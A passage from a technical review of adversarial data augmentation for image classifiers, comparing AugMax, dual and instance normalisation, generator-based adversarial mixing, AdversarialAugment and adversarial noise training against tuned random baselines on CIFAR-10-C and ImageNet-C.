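The rule of stopping at the first mistake comes from work on pixel attacks. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) argues that a full-strength attack can push images so far into another class's region that they mix with that class's own images and become hard to learn from. Stopping at the first mistake keeps them close to the boundary. It also adjusts the difficulty to the network, since a weak network makes a mistake after a step or two and a stronger one needs more steps.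 Each skipped step also saves a pass through the network.

Stopping at the model's first mistake also benefits augmentation, because the search has less opportunity to find images that no longer show their label. Such images can still occur if the random operations ruin the picture before the search begins. AugMax would then take one step from the ruined image, because it checks the prediction only after each step.

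### How far the search can move

The step size limits how uneven the chain weights can become. Suppose the three chains start with equal weights and one of them is always the most harmful. Its score rises by 0.1 per step, and the other two scores fall by 0.1 at most. After five steps the scores are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so the favoured chain's weight is

$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + 2e^{-0.5}} = \frac{e}{e + 2} \approx 0.58$$

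After ten steps it is $e^2/(e^2+2)$, or about 0.79. These are upper limits, as the search may stop early or change direction.

The weights that AugMix draws at random are often more uneven than this. Under its default distribution, the largest of the three weights averages 61%. Five adversarial steps starting from equal weights cannot make any weight that large. The last column of the table follows from the same distribution.

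| Search steps | Largest possible weight of the favoured chain | Random AugMix draws in which some chain has a larger weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 98% |
| 5 | 58% | 54% |
| 10 | 79% | 14% |

Unlike random mixing, the search chooses which chain to favour. Uneven random draws favour each of the three chains equally often, so the most harmful chain gets more than 58% of the weight in only 18% of all random draws.

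The starting point limits even that choice. Suppose the three chains start with random weights of 60%, 20% and 20%, and the second is the most harmful. After five steps in its favour, the weights are about 45%, 40% and 15%, so the first chain still has the largest weight, even though the adversary has been reducing it. Ten steps would raise the second chain to about 65%.

The search can change the original's share of the mixture, $m$, much more than it can change the chain weights. Each step moves $m$ by 0.1, so five steps can take it from 0.5 to 0 and remove the original. If an image starts at $m = 0.5$ with equal chain weights, the most harmful chain makes up 17% of the final picture. Five steps on the chain weights alone would raise this to 29%, five steps on $m$ alone would raise it to 33%, and both together would raise it to 58%. The altered chains will often be harder to classify than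 the original, so a good part of the search may consist of reducing the original's share.

A random method could imitate that part with little compute by drawing $m$ from a distribution that favours low values. How much this would help is an open question. In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues found that ImageNet-C results changed little across reasonable settings, including the coefficient that controls how uneven the random weights are. But changing that coefficient leaves the original image's average share at one half.

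### Separate normalisation for clean and altered images

AugMax also changes the network. Most image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside the network on a steady scale. For each channel (one of the many feature maps that a layer produces), the layer subtracts the mean $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, both measured over the current batch of images. It then multiplies by a learned number $\gamma$ and adds another, $\beta$:

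$$\hat{z} = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

If a batch contains both clean and adversarially altered images, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe the mixture and may suit neither kind. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, therefore gave the network two sets of batch normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for images with small adversarial pixel changes. They shared all other layers between the two kinds of image and discarded the second set of batch normalisation layers at test time.

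On ImageNet-C, the large network EfficientNet-B7 had an mCE of 59.4 without adversarial images. Adding them with a single set of normalisation layers lowered it to 56.0, and using two sets lowered it to 52.9, so the second set accounted for nearly half of the improvement. When Xie and colleagues added a third set for randomly augmented images, the accuracy of the smallest network, EfficientNet-B0, on clean ImageNet images rose from 77.6% to 77.9%, but the largest network did not improve.

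Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later questioned this explanation in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. They separated the two things a second set of layers provides, its own statistics ($\mu$ and $\sigma$) and its own learned parameters ($\gamma$ and $\beta$). They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images and pixel attacks, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong standard collection of attacks.

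| Separate for clean and attacked images | Changes up to 8 | Changes up to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| Statistics only | 43.0% | 10.6% |
| Learned parameters only | 44.6% | 23.4% |
| Both | 46.2% | 23.1% |

The limits are on the 0–255 brightness scale. For the larger changes, separate learned parameters give the full benefit, while separate statistics give less than half of it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network is learning two tasks, accuracy on clean images and robustness to attack, and that the extra parameters let it treat the two tasks differently.

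The choice of normalisation layers at test time was just as important. With the layers for attacked images, the network trained on the smaller changes classified 82.8% of clean images and 46.2% of attacked ones correctly. With the layers for clean images, the same network scored 94.9% and 0.1%. These results are for pixel attacks, not common corruptions, so the numbers don't carry over to AugMax. But a foggy test photograph belongs to neither training group, and any network with dual normalisation may score differently on such images depending on which layers process them.

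### Adding instance normalisation

AugMax images differ a lot from one another, since one may be mostly a posterised picture and the next mostly a sheared one. A single mean and standard deviation for all of them therefore fits each one badly. To address this, Wang and colleagues add a module called DuBIN (dual batch-and-instance normalisation), which combines dual batch normalisation with instance normalisation. Instance normalisation calculates the mean and standard deviation for each image separately.

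Suppose a channel has values of 1 and 3 for one image and 11 and 13 for another. Over the whole batch the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 5.1, so batch normalisation gives −1.2 and −0.8 for the first image and 0.8 and 1.2 for the second. Most of the remaining variation is the offset between the images. Instance normalisation gives −1 and 1 for both, which leaves only the pattern within each image.

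Instance normalisation could help with common corruptions even without an adversary, because it removes much of the shift or rescaling of pixel values that brightness, contrast and fog cause across a whole image. A fair test of the adversary must therefore give the random method the same normalisation layers.

Wang and colleagues ran that test on CIFAR-10-C with WRN40-2, a small Wide ResNet with 40 layers. These scores come from three training runs with different random seeds.

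| Training images | Normalisation | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | ordinary batch normalisation | 89.01% |
| AugMix | DuBIN | 89.74% |
| AugMax | dual batch normalisation (DuBN) | 89.60% |
| AugMax | DuBIN | 90.67% |

The full method, AugMax with DuBIN layers, lowers the error rate from 10.99% with ordinary AugMix to 9.33%, an improvement of 1.66 points. Adding DuBIN layers to AugMix, with no adversary, lowers the error rate to 10.26%, which accounts for 0.73 of those points. Replacing AugMix with AugMax while keeping the layers the same accounts for the remaining 0.93 points, which is the best available estimate of the search's contribution.

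The adversary also seems to depend on instance normalisation. Without it, AugMax scores about the same as AugMix with DuBIN (89.60% against 89.74%), and adding it raises AugMax's score by 1.07 points. This is consistent with AugMax images being too varied for one set of batch statistics. But the comparison doesn't include AugMax with ordinary batch normalisation or AugMix with dual batch normalisation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of each part of DuBIN.

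The consistency loss matters at least as much as the search. When Wang and colleagues lowered the loss weight on CIFAR-10 from their usual 10 to 1, AugMax's accuracy on corrupted images fell to 88.89%. This is below the accuracy of AugMix, which chooses augmentations at random but has a strong consistency loss. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern for rotations and shifts.

### Results on the main benchmarks

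Across three networks on CIFAR-10-C, AugMax with DuBIN improves on the best earlier method by 0.87 to 3.03 points of corruption accuracy. The gain reaches 3.49 points on CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, and 1.82 points on Tiny ImageNet-C, which has 200 classes and smaller images than ImageNet. These gains include the effect of DuBIN's normalisation. If normalisation contributes a similar share in every case to its share for WRN40-2, the search accounts for a little over half of each gain, but confirming this would require experiments on the other networks.

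On ImageNet-C, AugMax improves only slightly on AugMix. With a ResNet-18, AugMax reaches an mCE of 82.56, compared with 83.08 for AugMix. When both methods also use DeepAugment, AugMax scores 68.47 and AugMix scores 69.29. Clean accuracy is slightly lower with AugMax in both cases. An improvement of 0.52 in mCE corresponds to roughly 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on corrupted images. Adding DeepAugment, which involves no search, to the same AugMix baseline lowers mCE by 13.8 points.

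The ImageNet experiments used a different network, more classes and possibly fewer search steps than the CIFAR ones, and any of these could explain the smaller gain. The network may have been too small, since ResNet-18 has little capacity for 1,000 classes and MaxUp's results suggest that small networks benefit less from harder training images. If so, AugMax should do better with a larger network.

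A different group found some evidence for this. Huang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *IPMix*, trained a ResNet-50 with each method and measured an mCE of 67.4 for AugMax and 68.5 for AugMix. This 1.1-point lead is about twice the 0.52 points that Wang and colleagues found with a ResNet-18. It is unlikely to be chance, because other ResNet-50 results in the same paper vary by only about 0.2 points between runs. By that standard, the ResNet-18 lead is probably real too, but less certain.

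AugMax's harder mixtures improved the score on ImageNet-C, but Huang and colleagues also found that AugMax did worse than AugMix on three other tests. Its error was higher on clean images (22.9% against 22.6%) and on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions (62.1% against 61.8%). Its predictions were also less stable on ImageNet-P, which contains short sequences of frames in which an image changes gradually. The flip rate, a normalised measure of how often the prediction changes from one frame to the next, was 54.6 for AugMax and 52.3 for AugMix.

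### What happens when the search controls more

AugMax searches over the mixture, but one could just as naturally search over the strengths of the operations. Wang and colleagues built two other methods to find out which works better, and compared them with AugMax on CIFAR-100-C using a ResNet-18.

- **AdvMix** keeps the mixing random, as in AugMix. It draws five random sets of strengths, such as rotation angles and shift distances, and trains on the set with the highest loss.
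- **AdvMax** chooses the strengths in the same way and then searches for the worst mixture, as AugMax does. It also includes a stronger spatial attack called StAdv, which moves individual pixels by small distances.

| Method | What the search controls | Corruption accuracy on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | nothing | 62.67% |
| AdvMix | operation strengths | 56.89% |
| AdvMax | strengths, mixture and a spatial attack | 38.65% |
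| AugMax | mixture | 64.02% |

Searching over the strengths loses nearly six points, while searching over the mixture gains 1.35. Wang and colleagues explain that augmentation has to be both diverse and hard. AugMax keeps the operations and their strengths as varied as in AugMix, and makes only the combination harder. AdvMix's search reduces the variety because it keeps selecting the strongest settings, which are usually the hardest.

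This explanation is plausible, but a six-point drop is surprisingly large, because choosing the worst of five draws is a weak search. An AugMix image contains six operations on average. If the loss depended only on their total strength, and each strength were uniformly distributed, choosing the worst of five sets would raise the average strength only from 50% of the maximum to about 64%. The usual strengths may already be close to the limit of what a ResNet-18 can learn from, or Wang and colleagues may have tuned AdvMix less carefully than AugMax.

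The result also looks inconsistent with the gains that Engstrom and colleagues got from worst-of-ten training. This may be because they tested their networks on rotated and shifted images, so the hard training cases were directly relevant. CIFAR-100-C has no rotations or shifts, and a network that uses its capacity to handle extreme ones gains little robustness to noise or fog.

AdvMax is harder to interpret because it changes three things at once. Its score of 38.65% may be due to the combined search over strengths and mixture, or mainly to StAdv, which can alter an image in ways that no AugMix operation can. The comparison therefore shows that a sufficiently aggressive adversary is very harmful, but not which part of it causes the harm. None of the four methods varies diversity while keeping hardness fixed, or the reverse, so how much each matters separately remains a conjecture.

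*Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* (Blaas, Suau and colleagues, 2022) found that random augmentation was still competitive with an optimal adversarial policy. This is another reason to doubt that hardness is valuable in itself, because if the hardest augmentations were the best to train on, the optimal policy should have done clearly better. AugMax may therefore benefit from being mild. It moves the mixing weights only a little, stops at the model's first mistake and leaves most of the choices to chance.

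### How reliable the comparisons are

The AugMax paper repeats only its normalisation experiment with different seeds. For the other experiments, the spread that Huang and colleagues report for AugMix gives a rough idea of the noise, at about 0.12 to 0.15 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.21 to 0.25 on CIFAR-100-C. Chance is very unlikely to explain the losses of AdvMix and AdvMax, or even AugMax's 1.35-point lead over AugMix on CIFAR-100-C.

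Differences in training are a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues report two scores for AugMax with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100-C, 65.75% in the main results and 64.02% in the comparison with AdvMix and AdvMax. The gap of 1.73 points is larger than AugMax's lead over AugMix in that comparison, and several times larger than the usual variation between seeds. The two scores may come from different consistency weights, because the released code uses a weight of 1 for this network on CIFAR-100 and 10 for the other CIFAR experiments.

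The baseline's score varies just as much. AugMix with a ResNet-18 scores 62.67% on CIFAR-100-C in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, but 65.0% in those of Huang and colleagues (reported as an error of 35.0%). The second score is higher than the 64.02% of one AugMax network and within a point of the 65.75% of the other. The two groups trained their networks differently, so these scores don't show that AugMix is as good as AugMax. But the details of training can change a random method's score by more than the search does, and the search also needs extra training time.

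## Can a generative or image-to-image network supply the worst case?

AugMax can only blend images that fixed operations such as posterising have already altered. A neural network that generates or transforms images can produce many more kinds of alteration. It also has useful gradients throughout, so an adversary can backpropagate the classifier's loss through it to find which settings to change. But the wider range of alterations makes it easier to change an image so much that its label no longer fits, so each method needs a way to prevent this.

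### Swapping styles in a generator

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, used StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic images from lists of numbers called latents. Some latents control coarse features, such as the pose of a face, and others control fine ones, mainly the colour scheme. Gowal and colleagues assume that the fine latents never affect the label. Their method keeps an image's coarse latents $z_\parallel$ and searches for the replacement fine latents $\tilde z_\perp$ that give the highest loss:

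$$\max_{\tilde z_\perp}\; L\big(f_\theta(G(z_\parallel, \tilde z_\perp)), y\big)$$

where $G$ is the generator.

1. Before training, find latents that reproduce each training image. StyleGAN only turns latents into images, so this means starting from average latents and adjusting them until the output resembles the target.
2. During training, draw random fine latents, which amounts to borrowing the style of another image, and generate the mixed picture.
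3. Take seven gradient steps that raise the classifier's loss, keeping each latent within 0.03 of its starting value.
4. Do this from five random starts and train on the image with the highest loss.

The search thus picks the worst of five draws, with a small adjustment to each. For comparison, Gowal and colleagues trained classifiers with random mixing, which uses the same generator but takes one random style.

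Gowal and colleagues first tested the method on coloured versions of the handwritten digits in MNIST. In the training set each digit has its own typical colour, while in the test set the colours are random, so a classifier that relies on colour fails. Random and adversarial mixing both did better than standard training at every strength of this bias. When the generator produced all the colours about equally often, the two were nearly equal, at 99.11% for random mixing and 99.19% for adversarial mixing. When most of the colours were made rare by training the generator mainly on zeros, random mixing scored 97.63% and adversarial mixing 98.79%.

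A harder version used only red, green and blue digits and a linear classifier, which is too simple to learn much about colours that are rare in the training data.

| Generator's training digits | Random mixing | Adversarial mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased colours | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

Adversarial mixing scored about 85% however rare green and blue digits were. Random mixing was 3.5 points better when the colours were balanced, but much worse when 99.9% of the digits were red. Gowal and colleagues suggest that adversarial mixing did worse in the balanced case because adversarial training is unstable.

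The result for 99.9% red also suggests that the gradient steps matter. If the generator reproduces colours in proportion, five draws include a green or blue digit only about 0.5% of the time. Random mixing with 99% red includes one twice as often and scored 83.18%, so the five draws alone probably don't explain a score of 85%.

The second test used CelebA, a large set of face photographs labelled with 40 attributes. Adversarial mixing beat random mixing on all four attributes tested. For smiling, accuracy was 90.22% with standard training, 90.36% with random mixing and 92.29% with adversarial mixing. On the other three attributes, adversarial mixing led random mixing by 0.9 to 3.1 points. Gowal and colleagues infer that the test photographs differ slightly in style from the training photographs, but they did not check this directly. On one attribute, CutMix, a random augmentation that needs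 no generator, matched adversarial mixing (85.67% against 85.65%).

None of these experiments used CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C. Changing an image's colour scheme would at best imitate a few of the 15 corruptions, such as brightness and contrast, and would do little to prepare a network for noise or blur. The assumption about fine latents is less likely to hold on ImageNet, where colour helps distinguish some bird species.

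### A generator that has learned the corruptions

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, compared random and adversarial use of a generator on common corruptions themselves. They trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that takes a clean image $x$ and a code $z$ and returns an altered image $g(z, x)$. It learned from pairs of clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, covering the 12 blur, weather and digital corruptions at the highest severity. The permitted alterations of an image are then

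$$S(x) = \{\,g(z,x) : \|z\| \le \epsilon\,\}$$

Random augmentation samples codes from this set, and the adversary searches the set by gradient ascent. The last column of the table gives accuracy under a test-time search for the most harmful code up to size 10.2.

| Training images | The 12 corruptions | Three new corruptions | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corrupted images themselves | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
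| Random samples from the generator | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| Worst cases from the generator | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |

Using the generator helped, but searching it for worst cases barely changed average accuracy, even on new corruptions. The search raised worst-case accuracy by 12 points. Wong and Kolter found the same pattern in a second task, labeling the materials in photographs taken under different lighting. Using worst cases instead of random samples raised average accuracy only from 41.5% to 41.7%, but it raised worst-case accuracy from 24.7% to 35.4%.

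This setting is close to ideal for the random method. Wong and Kolter prove that random sampling from a well-trained generator of this kind produces real corruptions with high probability, so random training already includes the test corruptions often. By contrast, for the coloured digits with 99.9% red, random sampling hardly ever produces what the test requires. The generator learned from the benchmark's own corruptions, so the scores are not comparable with those of AugMix or AugMax. But both ways of using the generator had that advantage, so they can be compared fairly with each other.

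### The AdvMix for pose estimation

AdvMix is also the name of a third method, besides adversarial mixing and the AugMax paper's comparison method. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one behind AugMax, introduced it in *When Human Pose Estimation Meets Robustness*. Their networks locate people's joints in photographs. To test these networks, they applied the usual 15 corruptions at five severities to three pose datasets, creating COCO-C, MPII-C and OCHuman-C.

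AdvMix, a method for training pose-estimation networks, makes two randomly altered copies of each image. One has a grid of patches blanked out, and the other is altered by simple operations similar to AugMix's. A second network sets the weights for blending the two copies with the original at each pixel. It is trained alongside the pose network to raise that network's loss, so it learns to produce harmful blends in one pass, without a new search for each image.

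The following scores are average precision on COCO-C, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher means more accurate joints.

| How the altered images combine | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Standard training, no mixing | 53.3 |
| Random operations in sequence | 54.6 |
| Equal weights | 54.2 |
| Random weights, as in AugMix | 54.4 |
| Adversarial weights, one per image | 55.1 |
| Adversarial weights, one per pixel | 55.9 |

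Choosing one weight per image adversarially, which is close to what AugMax does, gained 0.7 points over random weights. Adversarial per-pixel weights gained another 0.8 points, perhaps because a person and the background can be blended differently. But per-pixel weights also allow blends that a single weight cannot produce, and there was no comparison with random per-pixel weights. The second gain could come from the greater variety of blends instead of the adversary.

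Separately from the search, the full method adds a loss that trains the pose network to match the predictions of a copy of itself trained on clean images. On MPII-C, standard training scored 80.1, adversarial mixing without this loss 81.7, and the full method 83.9, so the loss accounted for more than half of the gain. On COCO-C, it did not change the score under corruption.

### AdversarialAugment: searching a network's weights

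AdversarialAugment (AdA), by Calian and colleagues, uses gradient ascent to search for small changes to the weights of an image-to-image network. This search, with a single limit on the size of the changes, replaces DeepAugment's long list of hand-written random operations. AdA needs neither separate latents for style and content nor examples of the test corruptions.

Let $c_\phi$ be the image-to-image network, $\phi_i$ the weights of its $i$-th layer and $\delta_i$ the change to them. The adversary solves

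$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)), y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \nu\,\|\phi_i\|_2 \;\text{ for every layer } i$$

The default radius $\nu$ is 0.015, so if a layer's weights have a norm of 20, the change to that layer can have a norm of up to 0.3. The limit is relative to the norm of each layer's weights because a change that is harmless in a layer with large weights could severely disrupt one with small weights.

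For each training image, AdA does the following:

1. Give every layer a random change, in a random direction and with a random size up to the limit.
2. Pass the image through the altered network and the classifier, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the changes.
3. Move each change a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. If a layer's total change exceeds its limit, scale it back.
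4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, ten times in all for CIFAR-10 and three times for ImageNet, where the steps are larger.
5. Pass the image through the network once more, check that the result is not too damaged, and train the classifier on it.

The sharpening network EDSR has about 1.4 million weights, so the adversary has vastly more freedom than AugMax's, which sets three numbers. Small weight changes can still have large visible effects, and the fifth step guards against this. It measures damage by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and patterns in two images. If the altered image $\hat x$ is too far from the original, AdA replaces it with a blend:

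$$x_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\,x + \gamma\,\hat x$$

AdA computes the SSIM distance from the original for nine values of $\gamma$, fits a quadratic curve, and uses it to find the largest $\gamma$ that stays within the limit. For example, if the limit is 0.3, the altered image has a distance of 0.5, and a blend with $\gamma = 0.7$ has a distance of 0.3, AdA uses the blend, which is 70% altered. Calian and colleagues set the limit at 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and a much looser 0.7 for ImageNet. SSIM measures visual resemblance and ignores the label, so this check reduces the risk that an image no longer shows what its label describes, but doesn't eliminate it.

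The experiments included DeepAugment's two networks, EDSR and CAE, as well as a U-Net trained to fill in missing pixels and a VQ-VAE, which compresses an image into entries from a learned codebook. In the version with all four, each network supplies a quarter of every batch.

The combined method applies AdA to images that DeepAugment might already have distorted, then applies AugMix. AdA's optimization therefore excludes the AugMix operations, so the final image is not the worst case for the whole sequence.

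### Results on CIFAR-10-C

The table gives a ResNet-50's average error on CIFAR-10-C in percent. Each row adds AdA to a different set of random augmentations.

| Random augmentation | No AdA | U-Net | VQ-VAE | EDSR | CAE | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.37 | 23.11 | 26.77 | 15.47 | 29.15 | 18.49 |
| AugMix | 12.26 | 12.02 | 20.85 | 9.40 | 20.20 | 14.12 |
| DeepAugment | 11.94 | 13.09 | 26.35 | 12.37 | 27.98 | 21.70 |
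| AugMix and DeepAugment | 7.99 | 8.63 | 25.17 | 7.83 | 20.09 | 11.72 |

With EDSR, AdA nearly halves the error of standard training. It also raises clean accuracy from 91.2% to 93.4%, although 91.2% is low for this kind of network (the standard CIFAR-10 network of Kireev and colleagues reached 95.1%). But Calian and colleagues acknowledge that either random method does better than AdA by itself.

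Adding AdA to AugMix reduces the error from 12.26% to 9.40%, with improvements in all four groups of corruptions. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix instead reduces the error to 7.99% without any search.

Adding AdA with EDSR to the two random methods lowers the error by only 0.16 points, to 7.83%. The other three networks raise the error, and CAE and VQ-VAE raise it to more than 20%. Calian and colleagues suspect that these two blur the small images too heavily.

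The 0.16-point gain is probably too small to mean anything. When Calian and colleagues varied the radius from 0.0075 to 0.0225, the five errors were 7.99%, 8.41%, 7.83%, 8.06% and 8.10%. Only the default radius beat the baseline, and the five errors average 8.08%, slightly worse than the baseline. The errors also rise and fall irregularly as the radius grows, which suggests chance alone can move a result by a few tenths of a point.

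The gain also comes entirely from one corruption. AdA reduced the error on pixelation from 12.3% to 7.7%, which by itself lowers the average over all 15 corruption types by 0.31 points. The average error on the other 14 types rose from about 7.7% to 7.8%. A network built to sharpen low-resolution pictures may well produce distortions that resemble pixelation.

AdA did make this combination much more robust to deliberate attack, raising accuracy from 23.2% to 50.0% under pixel changes of up to 2 on the 0–255 scale. Wong and Kolter's results also show a clear benefit in the worst case and almost none on average.

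### Does random damage to the same network work?

To test whether AdA needs its search, Calian and colleagues varied the number of search steps. They used EDSR without AugMix or DeepAugment, and made each step larger when there were fewer. With no steps, the network's weights get only the random initial changes.

| Search steps | CIFAR-10-C error | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.35% | 8.99% |
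| 2 | 17.91% | 7.87% |
| 4 | 14.91% | 6.99% |
| 6 | 15.94% | 6.83% |
| 8 | 15.66% | 6.80% |
| 10 | 15.47% | 6.63% |

Within this small radius, the search is essential, because random changes barely improve on standard training, while two gradient steps bring most of the benefit. Four steps give the lowest error, so a longer search doesn't seem to help with corruptions, though it slightly reduces the error on clean images.

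But this is a weak version of random augmentation. A random direction among 1.4 million weights usually has little effect on the output, because its many small changes mostly cancel out, and the initial changes are only half the permitted size on average. A fairer random method would damage the network enough to alter the picture visibly, as DeepAugment does, and DeepAugment's error is 11.94%. That comparison is also inexact, because DeepAugment uses CAE as well and distorts more than the weights, but it does show that an image-to-image network can be very useful for augmentation without any search. The natural control would be to test random weight changes at several larger radii, which nobody appears to have done.

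### Results on ImageNet-C

On ImageNet-C, AdA improves the combined random baseline by much more. These figures are again for a ResNet-50.

| Network that AdA searches | mCE, AdA alone | mCE, with AugMix and DeepAugment | Clean accuracy, with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AdA | 82.40 | 70.05 | 71.57% |
| U-Net | 83.51 | 71.64 | 68.59% |
| VQ-VAE | 78.26 | 69.02 | 60.28% |
| EDSR | 79.59 | 64.31 | 72.03% |
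| CAE | 86.44 | 67.89 | 62.29% |
| All four | 75.03 | 62.90 | 69.26% |

AdA with four networks and no other augmentation has an mCE of 75.03, which is better than AugMix (77.12) but worse than DeepAugment (73.04). Adding AdA to the combination of AugMix and DeepAugment lowers mCE from 70.05 to 62.90.

The baseline on CIFAR-10-C misclassified only 8% of the corrupted images, while the corresponding baseline on ImageNet-C misclassified about 54%, so a further augmentation has many more errors to correct on ImageNet-C. Image size probably matters too. VQ-VAE and CAE were very harmful on CIFAR-10-C but improve the ImageNet baseline, perhaps because larger images remain recognisable after losing some fine detail.

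To save computation, Calian and colleagues trained on images shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels but tested at 224 by 224, so objects look about 1.75 times as large in testing as in training. Their baseline, DeepAugment with AugMix, scored 70.05, far worse than the 53.6 it scored in the original experiments at full resolution. AdA's best result, 62.90, is also worse than 53.6. The baseline is therefore unusually weak, and it is unclear how much of AdA's 7.15-point gain over it would remain at full resolution.

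The errors on individual corruptions strengthen this concern. With all four networks, AdA lowered the baseline's error on pixelation from 64.2% to 36.3% and its error on JPEG compression from 72.0% to 45.4%. After division by AlexNet's errors, these two changes account for about 5.5 of the 7.15 points. The baseline's JPEG error was also strangely high compared with the 55.9% from standard training, so part of AdA's gain came from correcting a problem that the random augmentations had introduced, at least at this resolution. But AdA also helped beyond such corruptions, raising accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R from 22.3% to 27.8%.

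The full combination lowers clean accuracy to 69.3%, compared with 71.6% for the random baseline and 74.9% for standard training. With EDSR alone, clean accuracy is 72.0%, slightly above the baseline, and mCE is 64.31, which is 5.7 of the 7.15 points of improvement. Adding the other three networks improves mCE by another 1.4 points but lowers clean accuracy by 2.8 points. For most purposes, using EDSR alone looks like the better choice.

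The extra networks are thus not the main source of the gain over the random baseline. They matter more when AdA is the only augmentation. In that setting, EDSR lowers mCE by 2.8 points and all four networks lower it by 7.4. This makes sense if the networks mainly add variety, because AugMix and DeepAugment already provide that in the combined version.

The search's own contribution is harder to determine. The random baseline already uses EDSR through DeepAugment, so AdA's further gain with EDSR can't come just from access to that network. But AdA also differs from DeepAugment in ways that don't involve the loss. It makes new distortions throughout training, whereas DeepAugment's copies can be made once and reused, and it spreads small changes over every layer instead of making drastic changes to a few. The test with zero search steps used only CIFAR-10. A similar test on ImageNet, with random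 weight changes large enough to distort the images as much as AdA does, would separate the effect of the search from that of fresh and differently distorted images.

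## Does a learned noise distribution beat well-tuned random noise?

Rusak and colleagues compared their method, adversarial noise training (ANT), with well-tuned random noise, a kind of control that AdversarialAugment lacks. Before adding an adversary, they tuned plain Gaussian noise until it outscored nearly every earlier method on ImageNet-C. The adversary changes only the distribution that the noise comes from, so comparing ANT with the tuned Gaussian noise gives a fairly direct estimate of what the adversarial search adds.

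### How the generator makes noise

ANT trains a small network, the generator, alongside the classifier. The generator makes noise for an image in four steps:

1. Draw a standard normal random number for each colour channel of each pixel.
2. Pass these numbers through four convolutional layers whose filters cover a single pixel (1x1). The noise at a pixel then depends only on the three numbers drawn there, so different pixels get independent noise.
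3. Add the original random numbers to the output. The generator's initial weights make the result Gaussian.
4. Scale the noise to a fixed total size and add it to the image, clipping any pixel value that leaves the valid range.

The size of the noise is the square root of the summed squared changes over all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image. ANT 1x1 fixes this size at 135, the average for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a 0–1 pixel scale, measured after clipping. This is a typical change of about 0.35 per value. Without a fixed size, the generator could raise the loss just by making the noise stronger.

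A second version, ANT 3x3, has one layer with filters that cover three by three pixels, so neighbouring pixels share some of their noise. The noise can then form small clumps, a little like snow. This extra freedom makes the noise more harmful, so Rusak and colleagues reduced its size to 70.

Training alternates between updating the generator to raise the classifier's loss and updating the classifier to lower it. Half of the images in each batch stay clean, 30% get noise from the current generator and 20% from saved earlier generators. This reuse, called replay, keeps the classifier from forgetting noise it has already learned to handle. Three times per epoch, Rusak and colleagues train a new generator from scratch against the current classifier and swap it in, because a generator can get stuck on one kind of noise. They call these restarts crucial but give no scores for training without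 them.

### Attacking a distribution instead of each image

An ordinary adversarial attack chooses a separate change $\delta$ for every image. ANT chooses one set of generator weights $\phi$ for all images and leaves the individual noise values to chance. For changes of the same size $\epsilon$, ANT's attack can never be the stronger one:

$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L(x+\delta)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2=\epsilon} L(x+\delta)\Big]$$

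Suppose one type of noise gives image A a loss of 2.0 and image B a loss of 0.2, and another type does the reverse. An attack that uses the worse type for each image gives an average loss of 2.0, while a single distribution for both images gives 1.1, however it mixes the two types.

The default generator has only 983 weights and doesn't take the image as input, so it can't produce patterns that follow an object's outline, as a pixel attack can. This may be why ANT avoids the damage that ordinary adversarial training did in the same tests. That training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%, and on fog from 45.8% to 5.8%. But the attack limit used in that training was not tuned for common corruptions.

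Learned noise is still a strong attack. Rusak and colleagues sampled a noise pattern for each test image and increased its size until a standard ResNet-50 misclassified the image. The median size needed was 39.0 for Gaussian noise, 39.1 for uniform noise and 16.2 for learned noise.

A calculation by Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, helps to explain why Gaussian and uniform noise are so similar. For weak Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected loss is approximately

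$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\delta)\big] \approx L(x) + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values, measures its curvature. The same formula holds for any independent noise with a mean of zero and the same variance, so the shape of the distribution hardly matters at this level of approximation. To do more harm at the same size, a generator has to shift the average colour, correlate the three colour channels or exploit effects that the approximation leaves out. The approximation is rough for noise as strong as ANT's, so this is only a partial explanation.

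### Tuning the random baseline

Earlier attempts to train on Gaussian noise had brought little or no improvement on other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues got a much larger improvement by starting with a trained network, keeping half of each batch clean and testing nine noise strengths. The best single standard deviation was about 0.5, higher than any used for Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (0.08 to 0.38). Training from scratch was worse than fine-tuning.

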